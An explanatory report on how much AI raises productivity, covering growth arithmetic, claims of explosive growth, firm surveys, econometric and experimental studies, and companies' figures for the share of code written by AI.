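# Measured productivity gains from AI and the claim of explosive economic growth

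## Productivity, growth rates and what is being claimed

Productivity is the output that workers, firms and whole countries get from a given amount of labour and equipment. Its growth is the main reason people in rich countries live better than their great-grandparents did. Artificial intelligence (AI) may raise productivity further, but people disagree sharply about how much. Most executives surveyed report that AI has so far had little effect on their firms' productivity. Some leaders and researchers at AI companies expect whole economies to grow by 10 percent a year before long, and a few talk of economies doubling twice within a decade. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

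The survey answers and the forecasts do not directly contradict each other, because executives describe the tools their firms have used so far, while the forecasters mostly have in mind AI that can do a large part of human work by itself. The two groups also tend to quote different measures: minutes saved on a task, output per employee, or growth in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year).

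### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. If a firm's ten employees each work 2,000 hours a year and together produce $1 million of output, after the cost of materials, its labour productivity is $50 an hour. Suppose the firm then buys AI software and computers, which raises the value of its capital (equipment, buildings, software) from $500,000 to $600,000, and the same ten people, working the same hours, now produce $1.1 million. Labour productivity rises 10 percent, to $55 an hour.

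Some of that gain is simply what a fifth more equipment would ordinarily bring. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all measured inputs together, strips it out. The usual calculation subtracts the growth of each input, weighted by the share of income that goes to it:

TFP growth ≈ output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labour share × growth in hours)

In the United States, about 60 percent of output goes to workers and 40 percent to the owners of capital, according to *What will our economic future look like?*, a set of scenarios from Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. If the firm divides its income the same way, its TFP growth is 10 − (0.4 × 20) − (0.6 × 0) = 2 percent. The other 8 points came from buying more equipment. Similarly, heavy spending on data centres can raise a country's labour productivity while TFP barely moves.

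### From a faster task to a more productive economy

A faster task, a more productive worker, a more productive firm and a more productive economy are different things, though people often treat them as one. Anthropic describes a job as a bundle of tasks, such as a nurse's rounds, blood draws, sorting of incoming patients by urgency, charting of vital signs and ordering of supplies. Suppose that charting takes two hours of an eight-hour shift and that AI halves the time. Charting is now twice as fast, but the nurse has gained only one hour in eight. If the nurse fills that hour with equally useful work, the nurse's productivity rises by about 14 percent, because seven hours now cover what used to take eight. It doesn't rise if the nurse spends the hour waiting for a doctor.

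The hospital can treat more patients only if it also has enough beds and surgeons, and it has to pay for the software. If it employs fewer nurses instead, its output per worker rises at once, but national output does not rise until the nurses who left find other work.

More of the gain is lost between the firm and the economy. An advertising agency that uses AI to win clients from a rival becomes more productive, but the rival becomes less so, and the national total hardly changes. The effect on GDP also depends on the size of the industry. An industry that makes up 5 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent more productive adds about half a percent to GDP. Economists use the term pass-through for the part of a gain at one stage that shows up in final output. Pass-through is not always small, because a discovery can be worth more to the economy than to the company that made it. A cheaper battery,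 for example, also benefits firms that did not invent it.

### Levels, growth rates and compounding

A gain that reaches the national figures can take two forms. One is a level effect, a one-time rise in output that leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. If an economy grows by 2 percent a year and AI makes it 10 percent more productive as it spreads over five years, growth runs at about 4 percent during those years and then returns to 2 percent. The country stays 10 percent richer than it would otherwise have been, but that percentage does not keep rising.

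A growth effect changes the growth rate itself. If AI permanently raised growth from 2 to 3 percent, the economy would be about 10 percent ahead of its old path after ten years and 63 percent ahead after fifty. In the first decade, a growth effect can look much like a level effect in the data, so we cannot tell from a few good years which one a country is experiencing.

Small differences in the growth rate produce very large differences in output over long periods, because growth compounds. At a steady annual rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which gives the following figures.

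| Annual growth | Output doubles in | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 15% | 5 years | 8 times | 66 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,600 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 33,000 times | 1.1 billion times |

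An economy growing 15 percent a year doubles in about five years, compared with 35 years at the familiar 2 percent. For this reason, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) recommends first deciding how much richer a country could plausibly be in 15 years, and then converting that into a growth rate. Doubling by 2041, which many people would consider a lot, takes only 4.7 percent a year. Moll and Imas add that growth will not jump overnight, so a slow start would require faster growth later to reach the same level. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, for example, it would have to average about 6.1 percent over the next ten for the economy to double on time.

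### Explosive growth and the two senses of "singularity"

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product of more than 30 percent a year. Gross world product is GDP for the whole planet, so a boom in one country would not meet the definition unless it pushed world growth above that rate. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu use the same threshold in their 2023 review of the arguments for and against explosive growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) describes this threshold as a tenfold increase over historic rates.

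An economic singularity is a different idea, because it concerns the shape of the growth path and not its speed at any moment. In ordinary exponential growth the rate stays constant, and output never becomes infinite however high that rate is. Now let the rate rise with the size of the economy:

growth rate = *a* × *Y*^*b*

Here *Y* is output and *a* and *b* are positive constants. If *b* equals 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 16 years, the next takes 8, then 4, then 2, so infinitely many doublings fit into 32 years, when the model's output becomes infinite. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the equation must stop applying before then. Davidson lists the infinity as one of the objections to models of this kind.

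For much of history, growth in world output tended to accelerate. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* uses estimates compiled by the economist Brad DeLong to list how long output took to double: 1,000 years for the doubling that ended in the year 1000, then 600, 200, 100 and 40 years. The shortest doubling took 15 years and ended in 1975, and doublings have since become longer again. Davidson describes a curve that David Roodman, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, fitted to data back to 10,000 BCE. Extended forward, the curve reaches infinity by 2047. Because the data for early centuries are poor and the acceleration stopped in the twentieth century, Davidson weighs this trend against the steady 2 percent growth of the past 150 years rather than simply extrapolating it.

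So one term can apply without the other. A world economy that grew by a steady 30 percent a year would be at the threshold of explosive growth without heading for a singularity. On Roodman's data, growth kept speeding up between 1400 and 1900, from about 0.3 to about 3 percent a year, but never came close to being explosive.

Many people in AI use "singularity" in a looser sense, to mean technical progress too fast for humans to follow. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used it this way on 17 October 2026 in the Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok. He told the audience of economists, bankers and policymakers that the singularity "is here", and cited the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Clark (2026) published the text two days later in the newsletter issue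 *Import AI 477*. In a later issue, *Import AI 480*, he defines the singularity as the period in which science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. That definition does not mention a growth rate or infinity.

The lecture's evidence is about what AI can do. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, rose from 2 percent at its launch in November 2024 to 94 percent. On TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a final score of 49, partly because the physicists rechecked their own answers and found mistakes. Clark extends this evidence to the economy by arguing that growth depends on new ideas, which have become harder to find even as the number of researchers has risen. The world has about 10 million scientists, and training new ones can take 10 or 15 years, whereas anyone with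 enough computers can copy an AI researcher at once. Clark argues that a billion virtual scientists could therefore reverse that trend, but also warns of limits at later stages, since many proposed drugs help little if laboratories can test only a few.

The lecture gives one figure for output. Clark said US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-esque conditions", in which AI could do a broad range of tasks by itself and spread quickly. This matches the most extreme of Anthropic's three scenarios, in which GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI and annual growth reaches 15 percent. The United States last grew that fast during the Second World War. But 15 percent is still only half the rate that counts as explosive, so a reader who takes "singularity" in the economists' sense will think Clark's claim about output is much larger than it is.

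### Who forecasts what

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made one of the lower prominent forecasts. Moll and Imas cite his remarks in *The New York Times* in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. They also quote *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which says the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond".

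Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further in a widely shared post that advised "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s". Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, endorsed it. Moll and Imas read the post as a forecast of 100 percent growth a year, but in the words they quote, Douglas doesn't say how many doublings he expects. One doubling over the decade requires growth of 7 percent a year, two require 15 percent, which is Amodei's upper figure, and only a doubling every year requires 100 percent.

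In a post of 24 December 2025, which the news site ForkLog reproduces, Musk wrote that double-digit growth was coming "within 12 to 18 months", or between late December 2026 and June 2027. He added that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years if "applied intelligence" is a proxy for economic growth, "which it should be". ForkLog takes the forecast to be about US GDP.

Of these statements, only Musk's double-digit forecast is unconditional; Amodei and Aschenbrenner say what AI could do. A single year of 10 percent growth is a much weaker claim than a decade at that average, particularly if the year follows a recession. A forecast for the United States is also weaker than one for the world.

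Economists' expectations have been far lower. Davidson reports a survey that asked experts about growth up to 2100. Every respondent thought it 90 percent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average, although the survey did not prompt them to think about advanced AI. Moll and Imas did consider advanced AI, and they expect its abilities to keep rising fast. They regard 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet money that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

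## Productivity gains at firms that use AI

Economists have three kinds of evidence on the effects of the AI that firms already use: surveys of executives, company accounts and experiments. The surveys show little effect so far. Estimates from company accounts range from no gain to about 1 percentage point of extra growth a year at firms that expanded their AI staff unusually fast. Experiments have found larger gains, but only in particular parts of a business.

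### What executives report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69 percent of the firms used AI. The share ranged from 59 percent in Australia to 78 percent in the United States, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper.

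Yet 89 percent of the executives reported that AI had not affected labour productivity (sales per employee) over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment. The average productivity gain was 0.29 percent over the whole three years. If that average includes the firms that reported no change, the other 11 percent gained about 2.6 percent on average, so a few firms may have benefited noticeably.

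The same executives expect more from the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and cut employment by 0.7 percent. The productivity gain is slightly less than half a percent a year. AI would have to add 2 or 3 percentage points to annual growth to reach the baseline that Moll and Imas expect. American executives are more optimistic and expect a productivity gain of 2.3 percent over the three years, while a separate group of about 3,000 American employees expects 0.9 percent. The employees also think AI will add jobs at their firms, whereas the executives plan to cut jobs, mostly by hiring fewer people.

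An executive knows what the firm sells and how many people it employs, but not what it would have sold without AI. When sales move by several percent a year for other reasons, a gain of half a percent is easy to miss, so some of the firms that reported "no effect" probably had small gains. Executives' forecasts are even weaker evidence, because they depend on how executives feel about AI as well as what they know about their firms.

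Firms that count as AI users may also use it very little. The executives in the survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The share of firms that count as users also depends heavily on who runs the survey and how they ask. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey of American firms from the same three months. It found that only 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Most American firms are very small, and small firms use AI less, which probably explains part of the difference from 78 percent. The rest may come from what people understand by "use". An average for all AI users therefore combines firms where a few people draft emails with a chatbot and firms that have rebuilt their operations around AI.

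### Perceived gains and gains in revenue

Near the end of 2025, 734 financial executives in the United States answered questions about productivity in two different forms. The survey is the work of Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They asked how much AI had changed output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. From the answers on revenue and employment they calculated a second figure for productivity:

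implied productivity gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

If AI raised a firm's revenue by 1 percent and reduced its employment by half a percent, for instance, the implied gain in output per worker would be 1.5 percent. The executives' direct estimates were higher than the gains implied by their answers on revenue and employment, though the two methods should give similar results. For 2025, the executives reported an average gain of 1.8 percent, against an implied 0.6 percent, according to the paper's *AI Survey Appendix*. For 2026, they expected a gain of 3.0 percent, against an implied 1.8 percent.

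*AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), a summary of the study, describes this as measured gains lagging perceived ones. But the 0.6 percent also comes from the executives' estimates of AI's effect, not from company accounts. The estimates are rough because respondents chose from ranges such as 1 to 5 percent, which the researchers counted as 3 percent. If a fifth of firms had chosen that range for revenue and the rest had reported no change, the average would have been 0.6 percent.

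Baslandze and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to delay. Staff may already finish some tasks faster but still spend much of their time learning and testing the tools, and a better product takes time to bring in sales. In all four sectors of the survey, the gain executives reported for 2025 was close to the implied gain for 2026, which would fit a delay of about a year. However, the 2026 figure is a forecast, so the match shows only that executives expect the revenue to come.

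The gap could also persist. An employee can produce drafts and analyses faster without the firm having anything more to sell, just as a nurse can save an hour and then have to wait for a doctor. Some executives may be too optimistic about a tool they decided to buy.

Baslandze and colleagues compared firms by their reasons for investing in AI and found that those with the largest implied gains were mostly not using it to cut costs. The implied gain for 2025 was about 0.8 percentage points higher at firms whose executives rated developing or improving products as very important than at otherwise similar firms. The difference was about the same where executives wanted to reach or serve customers better. There was no clear difference where they wanted to reduce labour costs, although cost cutting was somewhat more important at larger firms. These are correlations among about 350 firms, and the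 stated reasons explain little of the variation in implied gains.

A firm that uses AI to win customers may be taking them from a competitor, as with the advertising agency described earlier, without adding to national output. A new product that people value does add to output, but a survey of revenue cannot separate the two cases. The emphasis on sales helps explain why the executives expected AI to reduce total US employment by less than 0.4 percent in 2026.

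Most of these firms spend little on AI. The median firm with fewer than 500 workers expected to spend $12,500 in 2026, and the median larger firm $300,000, in both cases mainly on subscriptions, services and training. The researchers calculate that additional capital accounts for only about 15 percent of the average implied gain. The rest is total factor productivity in a loose sense, because it includes any change in the firm's prices and in what it buys from suppliers.

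### What company accounts show

Researchers can get a firm's sales and staff numbers from its accounts, without relying on anyone's impression of AI. But accounts do not record how much AI the firm uses, so researchers have to infer that from other data. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, argues that the choice of data can change the conclusion, because datasets differ in whether they capture the invention of AI or its use, and whether they capture what a firm builds itself or what it buys.

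#### AI staff and productivity

*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) looks at the share of a firm's workers who hold AI jobs. The approach builds on *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024), which measured firms' investment in AI from their employees' résumés. A retailer that hires machine-learning engineers to forecast demand scores highly on a measure of this kind, while a law firm where every lawyer uses a chatbot may score zero.

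The study covers 2018 to 2024. *Fact of the Week* (Long 2026), a note for the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, reports the main results. At firms where the share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster, sales per worker grew by 6.2 percentage points more over the six years, and TFP by 7.5 points more. A standard deviation measures how much firms differ from one another. If the differences follow a bell curve, a firm one standard deviation above the average is ahead of about 84 percent of firms. The result compares a firm that expanded its AI staff unusually fast with an average one, and the gap is roughly 1 percentage point of productivity growth a year. It does not measure how much the average firm gained from AI.

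If both results use the same measure of output, the firms with more AI staff did not pull ahead by giving each worker more equipment. That would have raised sales per worker by more than TFP. Babina and colleagues point instead to "organization capital", a firm's own systems, processes and know-how. Long reports that 58 percent of AI jobs involve building it, compared with 31 percent of other jobs. Babina has found that the gains are largest where AI staff do this kind of work, especially at firms that had little organization capital to begin with.

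#### European firms and their American counterparts

A firm's decision to adopt AI may depend on how well it is doing, so comparisons of users with non-users are hard to interpret. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, address this problem in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* with data on more than 12,000 firms. They estimate that AI raises labour productivity at firms in the European Union by 4 percent.

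Their method relies on an instrument, a variable that affects whether a firm adopts AI but has no other connection to its productivity. According to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, the researchers matched each European firm with American firms of the same sector, size, investment intensity and other characteristics, and used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI as the instrument. If many manufacturers in Ohio use AI, it is probably useful for that type of business, so a similar German manufacturer is more likely to use it too. But the quality of the German firm's management cannot influence how many of the Ohio firms use AI.

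The last step is to compare productivity across European firms according to the adoption that the American figures predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of European firms use AI where adoption among their American counterparts is high, and 20 percent where it is low. Suppose also that productivity is 0.8 percent higher in the high-adoption group, after adjusting for other differences. If AI is the only reason, then 20 percentage points of extra adoption produced a gain of 0.8 percent, and the gain for a firm that goes from no AI to AI is

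0.8 percent ÷ 0.20 = 4 percent

The method fails if the same types of firm are becoming more productive than others in both the United States and Europe for reasons other than AI. Large online retailers, for example, might adopt AI early in both places and also benefit from a shift to online shopping. The American adoption rate would then predict higher productivity in Europe even if AI contributed nothing. Matching on sector and size reduces this risk but cannot remove it, because American adoption rates differ between types of firm for reasons that may also affect productivity directly.

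*AI adoption, productivity and employment* describes the 4 percent gain in its summary as a short-run effect on the level of productivity. It attributes the gain to more capital per worker and finds no loss of jobs. Medium and large firms gained the most. The effect would be modest for a whole economy. If every firm adopted AI and gained 4 percent, output per worker would rise once by about as much as it normally does in two years.

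#### The S&P 500

The largest listed American companies show no such gain. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 510 companies from 2016 to 2025 using their 10-K filings, annual reports in which US law forbids materially misleading statements. They extracted every paragraph that mentioned AI and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company for each year. A score of 1 means no evidence of current use, 3 means the company has put AI into specific products or processes, and 5 means AI is central to its strategy and operations. In 2025, 11 percent of the companies scored 5 and another 10 percent scored 4. Two-thirds of these were technology firms.

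Yu and colleagues then compared each company with itself in other years and with other companies in the same year. Outside the technology sector, revenue per employee was about 4 percent lower when a company was exploring AI or running pilots than when it had none. Companies with a score of 5 showed practically no difference. The researchers summarise these results as no significant association between AI and productivity, though the 4 percent shortfall at the early stages is statistically significant.

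The result for the most advanced users is also very imprecise. Given the standard error that Yu and colleagues report, the true figure outside technology could range from a loss to a gain of about 7 percent. The 4 percent gain found in Europe is well within that range.

The scores add to the uncertainty because they reflect what companies choose to write. Apple received the lowest score in all ten years. The restaurant chain Chipotle scored 4 in 2018 and 1 from 2020 to 2024, although a company seldom gives up that much technology in two years. Random errors of this kind tend to push an estimated effect towards zero. However, the scores vary across industries in much the same way as the Census Bureau's survey answers and data on corporate card payments for AI services.

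Net profit margins followed a different pattern. Outside technology, they were 2 to 3 percentage points lower at companies in the early stages of AI adoption and 12.6 points higher at companies that had deeply integrated AI. Since the baseline margin is about 12 percent, deep adoption would have roughly doubled profitability, which is hard to believe as an effect of AI alone. Only 19 companies outside technology had reached that stage, and Yu and colleagues stress that none of their results establish cause and effect.

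### Experiments in online retail

Experiments address selection directly by assigning AI at random. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven trials that a large cross-border shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. In each, the platform added generative AI to one part of its business for a random group of customers or products and left prices and everything else unchanged. The researchers had detailed sales data for five of them.

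| Use of generative AI | What the control group received | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | An automatic notice that no service was available | +16.3% |
| Translating and refining search queries | Basic translation of the query | +2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | The existing description, if there was one | +2.1% |
| Writing marketing messages | Messages written by staff | +1.6% (not significant) |
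| Writing titles for Google ads | Titles written by sellers | −4.5% (not significant) |

The platform supplied only its own analysis for the other two trials. Its data scientists found that AI agents raised the success rate in disputes over refunded card payments by 15 percent and live translation raised customers' satisfaction with the help desk by 5.2 percent.

The size of the gain depends largely on what AI replaced. The chatbot's 16.3 percent gain is relative to no service at all, because the platform normally reserved its human agents for problems after a purchase. In additional trials, the chatbot did about as well as human agents. Customers served by the chatbot, with a human taking over when necessary, spent 11.5 percent more than customers served only by humans, though the evidence for that difference is weaker. AI did worst with ad titles, where sellers already knew which keywords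 attract buyers and the platform had not trained the model for the task.

More customers bought something, but they did not spend more per purchase. They also did not return more goods or leave worse ratings. The researchers estimate that the four successful applications together added about $5 in sales per consumer per year.

Extra sales are not the same as higher productivity, however. The trials held other inputs fixed, so the platform sold more with the same staff, but the figures do not subtract the cost of building and running the AI. Other shops may have lost some of these sales. The trials were short, and the platform's managers had picked the parts of the business that looked most promising. Two of the five authors consulted for the company during the project, and a third was its employee. On the other hand, the AI dates from 2023 and 2024, and current models are far more capable.

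Earlier research mostly measured the output of individual workers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer support found a gain of about 15 percent. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) combined the studies available by May 2025 and found an average gain of 17 percent. It also found some evidence that experiments produce higher figures than studies of AI in ordinary use. One likely reason is that, as Imas points out in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, experimenters tell everyone to use AI and usually train them to do so. In an ordinary firm, many people with access to AI hardly use it.

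### Whether AI caused the gains

Outside experiments, stronger firms tend to adopt AI first. In *How Organizations Use AI*, an OpenAI study, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) matched the company's business customers with financial data on American public companies. Firms that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable than firms that had not, and they spent more heavily on research and on sales and administration. Yotzov and colleagues also found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI. A simple comparison would therefore put AI users ahead even if AI had no effect.

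The S&P 500 study is a good example of how much this can matter. Outside technology, companies with deep AI integration had a ratio of market value to book value about 48 percent higher than companies without AI. But when Yu and colleagues compared each company with its own past, the ratio was 23 percent lower. Much of that drop came from two firms, Align Technology and Paycom, whose share prices fell because of weak demand and slow growth while they happened to be adopting AI. Without them the ratio was still 13 percent lower, but the evidence for any difference was weak. So the 48 percent gap is probably due more to existing differences between the firms that adopted AI and those that didn't than to the effects of AI.

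Comparing a firm with its own past removes the effect of lasting advantages, such as a famous brand. It can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes made at the same time, such as when a new chief executive brings in AI and reorganises production in the same year. Long reports that the result found by Babina and colleagues survived checks for acquisitions, offshoring, industry and pandemic shocks, and trends that had begun earlier. These checks make it less likely that the firms were growing faster anyway. But good managers may still both hire AI staff and raise productivity in other ways.

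Sales per worker can also rise without any increase in what workers produce:

sales per worker = price × quantity sold ÷ number of workers

A software company that adds an AI feature and raises its price by 5 percent will report 5 percent more sales per worker if it keeps all its customers. If the feature is worth the money, part of that increase is a real improvement. If customers pay only because switching is difficult, the increase is a transfer from them to the company. Outsourcing also raises sales per worker, since contractors are not counted as workers. National statisticians try to correct for prices and for purchases from other firms, so a gain in a company's sales per worker may not show up in their figures.

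The results for AI staff are weak evidence about the effects of generative AI. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, about two-thirds of the way through the period that Babina and colleagues studied. Before then, much of AI specialists' work used older kinds of machine learning for tasks such as predicting demand or detecting fraud. A firm can now subscribe to a capable AI model without hiring any specialists. This costs far less than building its own systems and changing its processes to fit them, but the firm may also gain less.

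All these problems could make AI look more useful than it is, but early costs make it look less useful. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 and found that productivity fell significantly when firms introduced AI. Factories accumulated half-finished goods, bought robots and shed workers while they adjusted. Early adopters that got through the initial decline later grew faster on average. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, and a study that ends too soon will measure only the decline. The J-curve could explain the 4 percent shortfall at S&P 500 companies in the exploring and pilot stages, but so could the simpler possibility that companies turn to AI when business is going badly.

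### Why the estimates differ

The studies do not measure the same thing, so their figures can differ widely and still all be correct.

| Study | What counts as AI | What the figure describes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Any current use | Executives' view of the past three years | 0.29% on average |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Use of AI by the firm | Revenue and employment effects that executives reported for 2025 | 0.6% |
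| Babina and colleagues | Growth in the share of AI workers | Extra growth in sales per worker over six years, per standard deviation | 6.2 points |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Adoption by the firm | Level of labour productivity with AI compared with none | 4% |
| Yu and colleagues | Statements in annual reports | Revenue per employee at deeply integrated firms | No clear effect |
| Fang and colleagues | Generative AI in one part of a platform | Sales to the customers in each trial | None to 16.3% |

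The large effects in experiments are consistent with the small ones in surveys because employees use AI for only a small part of their week. American employees in the NBER survey used it for 1.8 hours a week on average. If AI made them 17 percent more productive during that time, as in the average study that Coupé and Wu reviewed, they did work that would otherwise have taken about 2.1 hours and saved roughly 18 minutes, or 0.8 percent of a 40-hour week. That is close to the 0.6 percent that Baslandze and colleagues calculated for 2025. This calculation will become less reliable as firms use more AI agents, which can work for hours after a few minutes of instruction.

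The European estimate is harder to reconcile with what executives report. If 69 percent of firms use AI and each gained 4 percent, the average gain would be 2.8 percent, almost ten times the 0.29 percent in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues. Executives could easily overlook a gain spread over several years, and the two studies may count different firms as users. Even so, a gap this large suggests that 4 percent is too high for the light use typical at the end of 2025, or that it applies mainly to the medium and large firms where Aldasoro and colleagues found most of the gains.

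All of these estimates also cover a period when firms used much less AI than they do now. Chatterji and colleagues found that the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced for customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that had adopted it by June 2025. Company accounts for 2025 cover only the beginning of that rise, and the online retail experiments ended a year before it began.

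## The share of code written by AI and the software it yields

Programmers adopted generative AI earlier than most other workers and use it more heavily, so any large gain in productivity should appear in software first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic report that AI now writes three-quarters or more of their code. Output of finished software has grown much less. At firms that adopted AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, completed work rose by no more than 12 percent and perhaps not at all. Among individual developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code, software releases rose by about 30 percent.

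### What counts as AI-written code

A company that reports a share of AI-written code has to decide which code to credit to AI and which to include in the total. In June 2024, *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) put AI's share at 50 percent. Google calculated this by dividing the characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones engineers typed, excluding anything pasted from elsewhere. Four months later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of new code at more than a quarter (McKenna, 2024, *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI*). Google's engineers were increasingly using AI, so the lower figure almost certainly comes from a different way of counting.

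The measured share can depend heavily on the definition. Suppose an engineer accepts a 400-character suggestion, deletes half of it, types 200 characters and pastes 400 from an older program. By Google's 2024 definition, AI wrote 67 percent of the code (400 of the 600 characters accepted or typed). The saved code has 800 characters, of which 200, or 25 percent, came from AI. If every change made with any AI help counts as AI-written, the share is 100 percent.

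Other figures count larger units, such as commits and pull requests. A commit is a small set of saved changes, and a pull request asks colleagues to review changes and merge them into the shared code. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents opened more than 40 percent of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. These percentages don't measure the share of code written by AI either, because a pull request can contain one line or ten thousand, and people may change it before they merge it.

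Google's latest figure counts AI-generated code that engineers approved and excludes what they rejected. AI can write most of the code and still complete few changes alone. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

### Company figures and surveys

AI generated 75 percent of new code at Google in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, according to Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026). Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. That share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

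OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, estimated in spring 2026 that AI was writing about 80 percent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). Two other OpenAI figures are easy to misread. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "Codex users" wrote almost all new code at the company. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and engineers who use it can still write much of their code by hand. OpenAI has also reported that Codex produces 99.8 percent of the company's weekly output tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models generate. That count includes everything Codex writes for the legal and finance departments but excludes what engineers type themselves.

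Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that software had written perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the code in the company's repositories, where it stores its projects. Taken literally, his estimate covers all of that code, including code written before generative AI existed.

Some individuals report an even higher share of AI-written code. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI wrote all of his code (Nolan 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). But engineers who build a coding agent are unusually skilled with it and have an obvious reason to use it for everything.

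Surveys cover a more ordinary group of programmers, but they rely on people's estimates of their own work. Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, asked developers how much of the code they contributed in 2025 had been "generated or significantly assisted" by AI. The 979 answers averaged 42 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Everyone in the survey had used AI at work, so the figure for all developers was probably lower. Managers seem to give higher estimates. In a survey for the software company New Relic, two-thirds of 200 American technology managers put AI's share of their organisation's weekly code between 51 and 75 percent. All 200 managers came from larger companies that already used AI to write software.

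The largest recent survey is JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), which polled more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. On average, respondents said that agents wrote 47 percent of their code entirely, and that they wrote 38 percent themselves with some AI help and 27 percent without AI. These figures add up to 112 percent because respondents chose from ranges, such as 21 to 40 percent, and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. If we scale the figures down to total 100 percent, agents wrote 42 percent of the code and AI was involved in 76 percent.

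Sonar's 42 percent includes code that AI only helped with, so the 76 percent is a better comparison than the 47 percent. "Some" help is a looser standard than "significant" help, but AI's part in coding probably still grew much faster between the two surveys than the headline figures suggest. About 22 percent of developers had agents write more than four-fifths of their code, with the proportion at about a third in China, Japan and South Korea and about 16 percent in Europe.

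| Whose code | Period | What the figure counts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | April 2026 | New code that AI generated and engineers approved | 75% |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Merged code that Claude wrote | More than 80% |
| OpenAI | Spring 2026 | The company's code, as its president estimated | About 80% |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | Code in its repositories, as its chief executive estimated | 20–30% |
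| Developers in Sonar's survey | 2025 | Code that AI generated or significantly assisted | 42% |
| Developers in the JetBrains survey | Mid-2026 | Code that agents wrote entirely | 47% |

### Amodei's forecast

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. He was talking about programming in general. In September, when the six months were up, he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In a later interview he called the forecast "absolutely true" within the company, but when the interviewer asked whether this meant all of Anthropic's code, he replied "on many teams".

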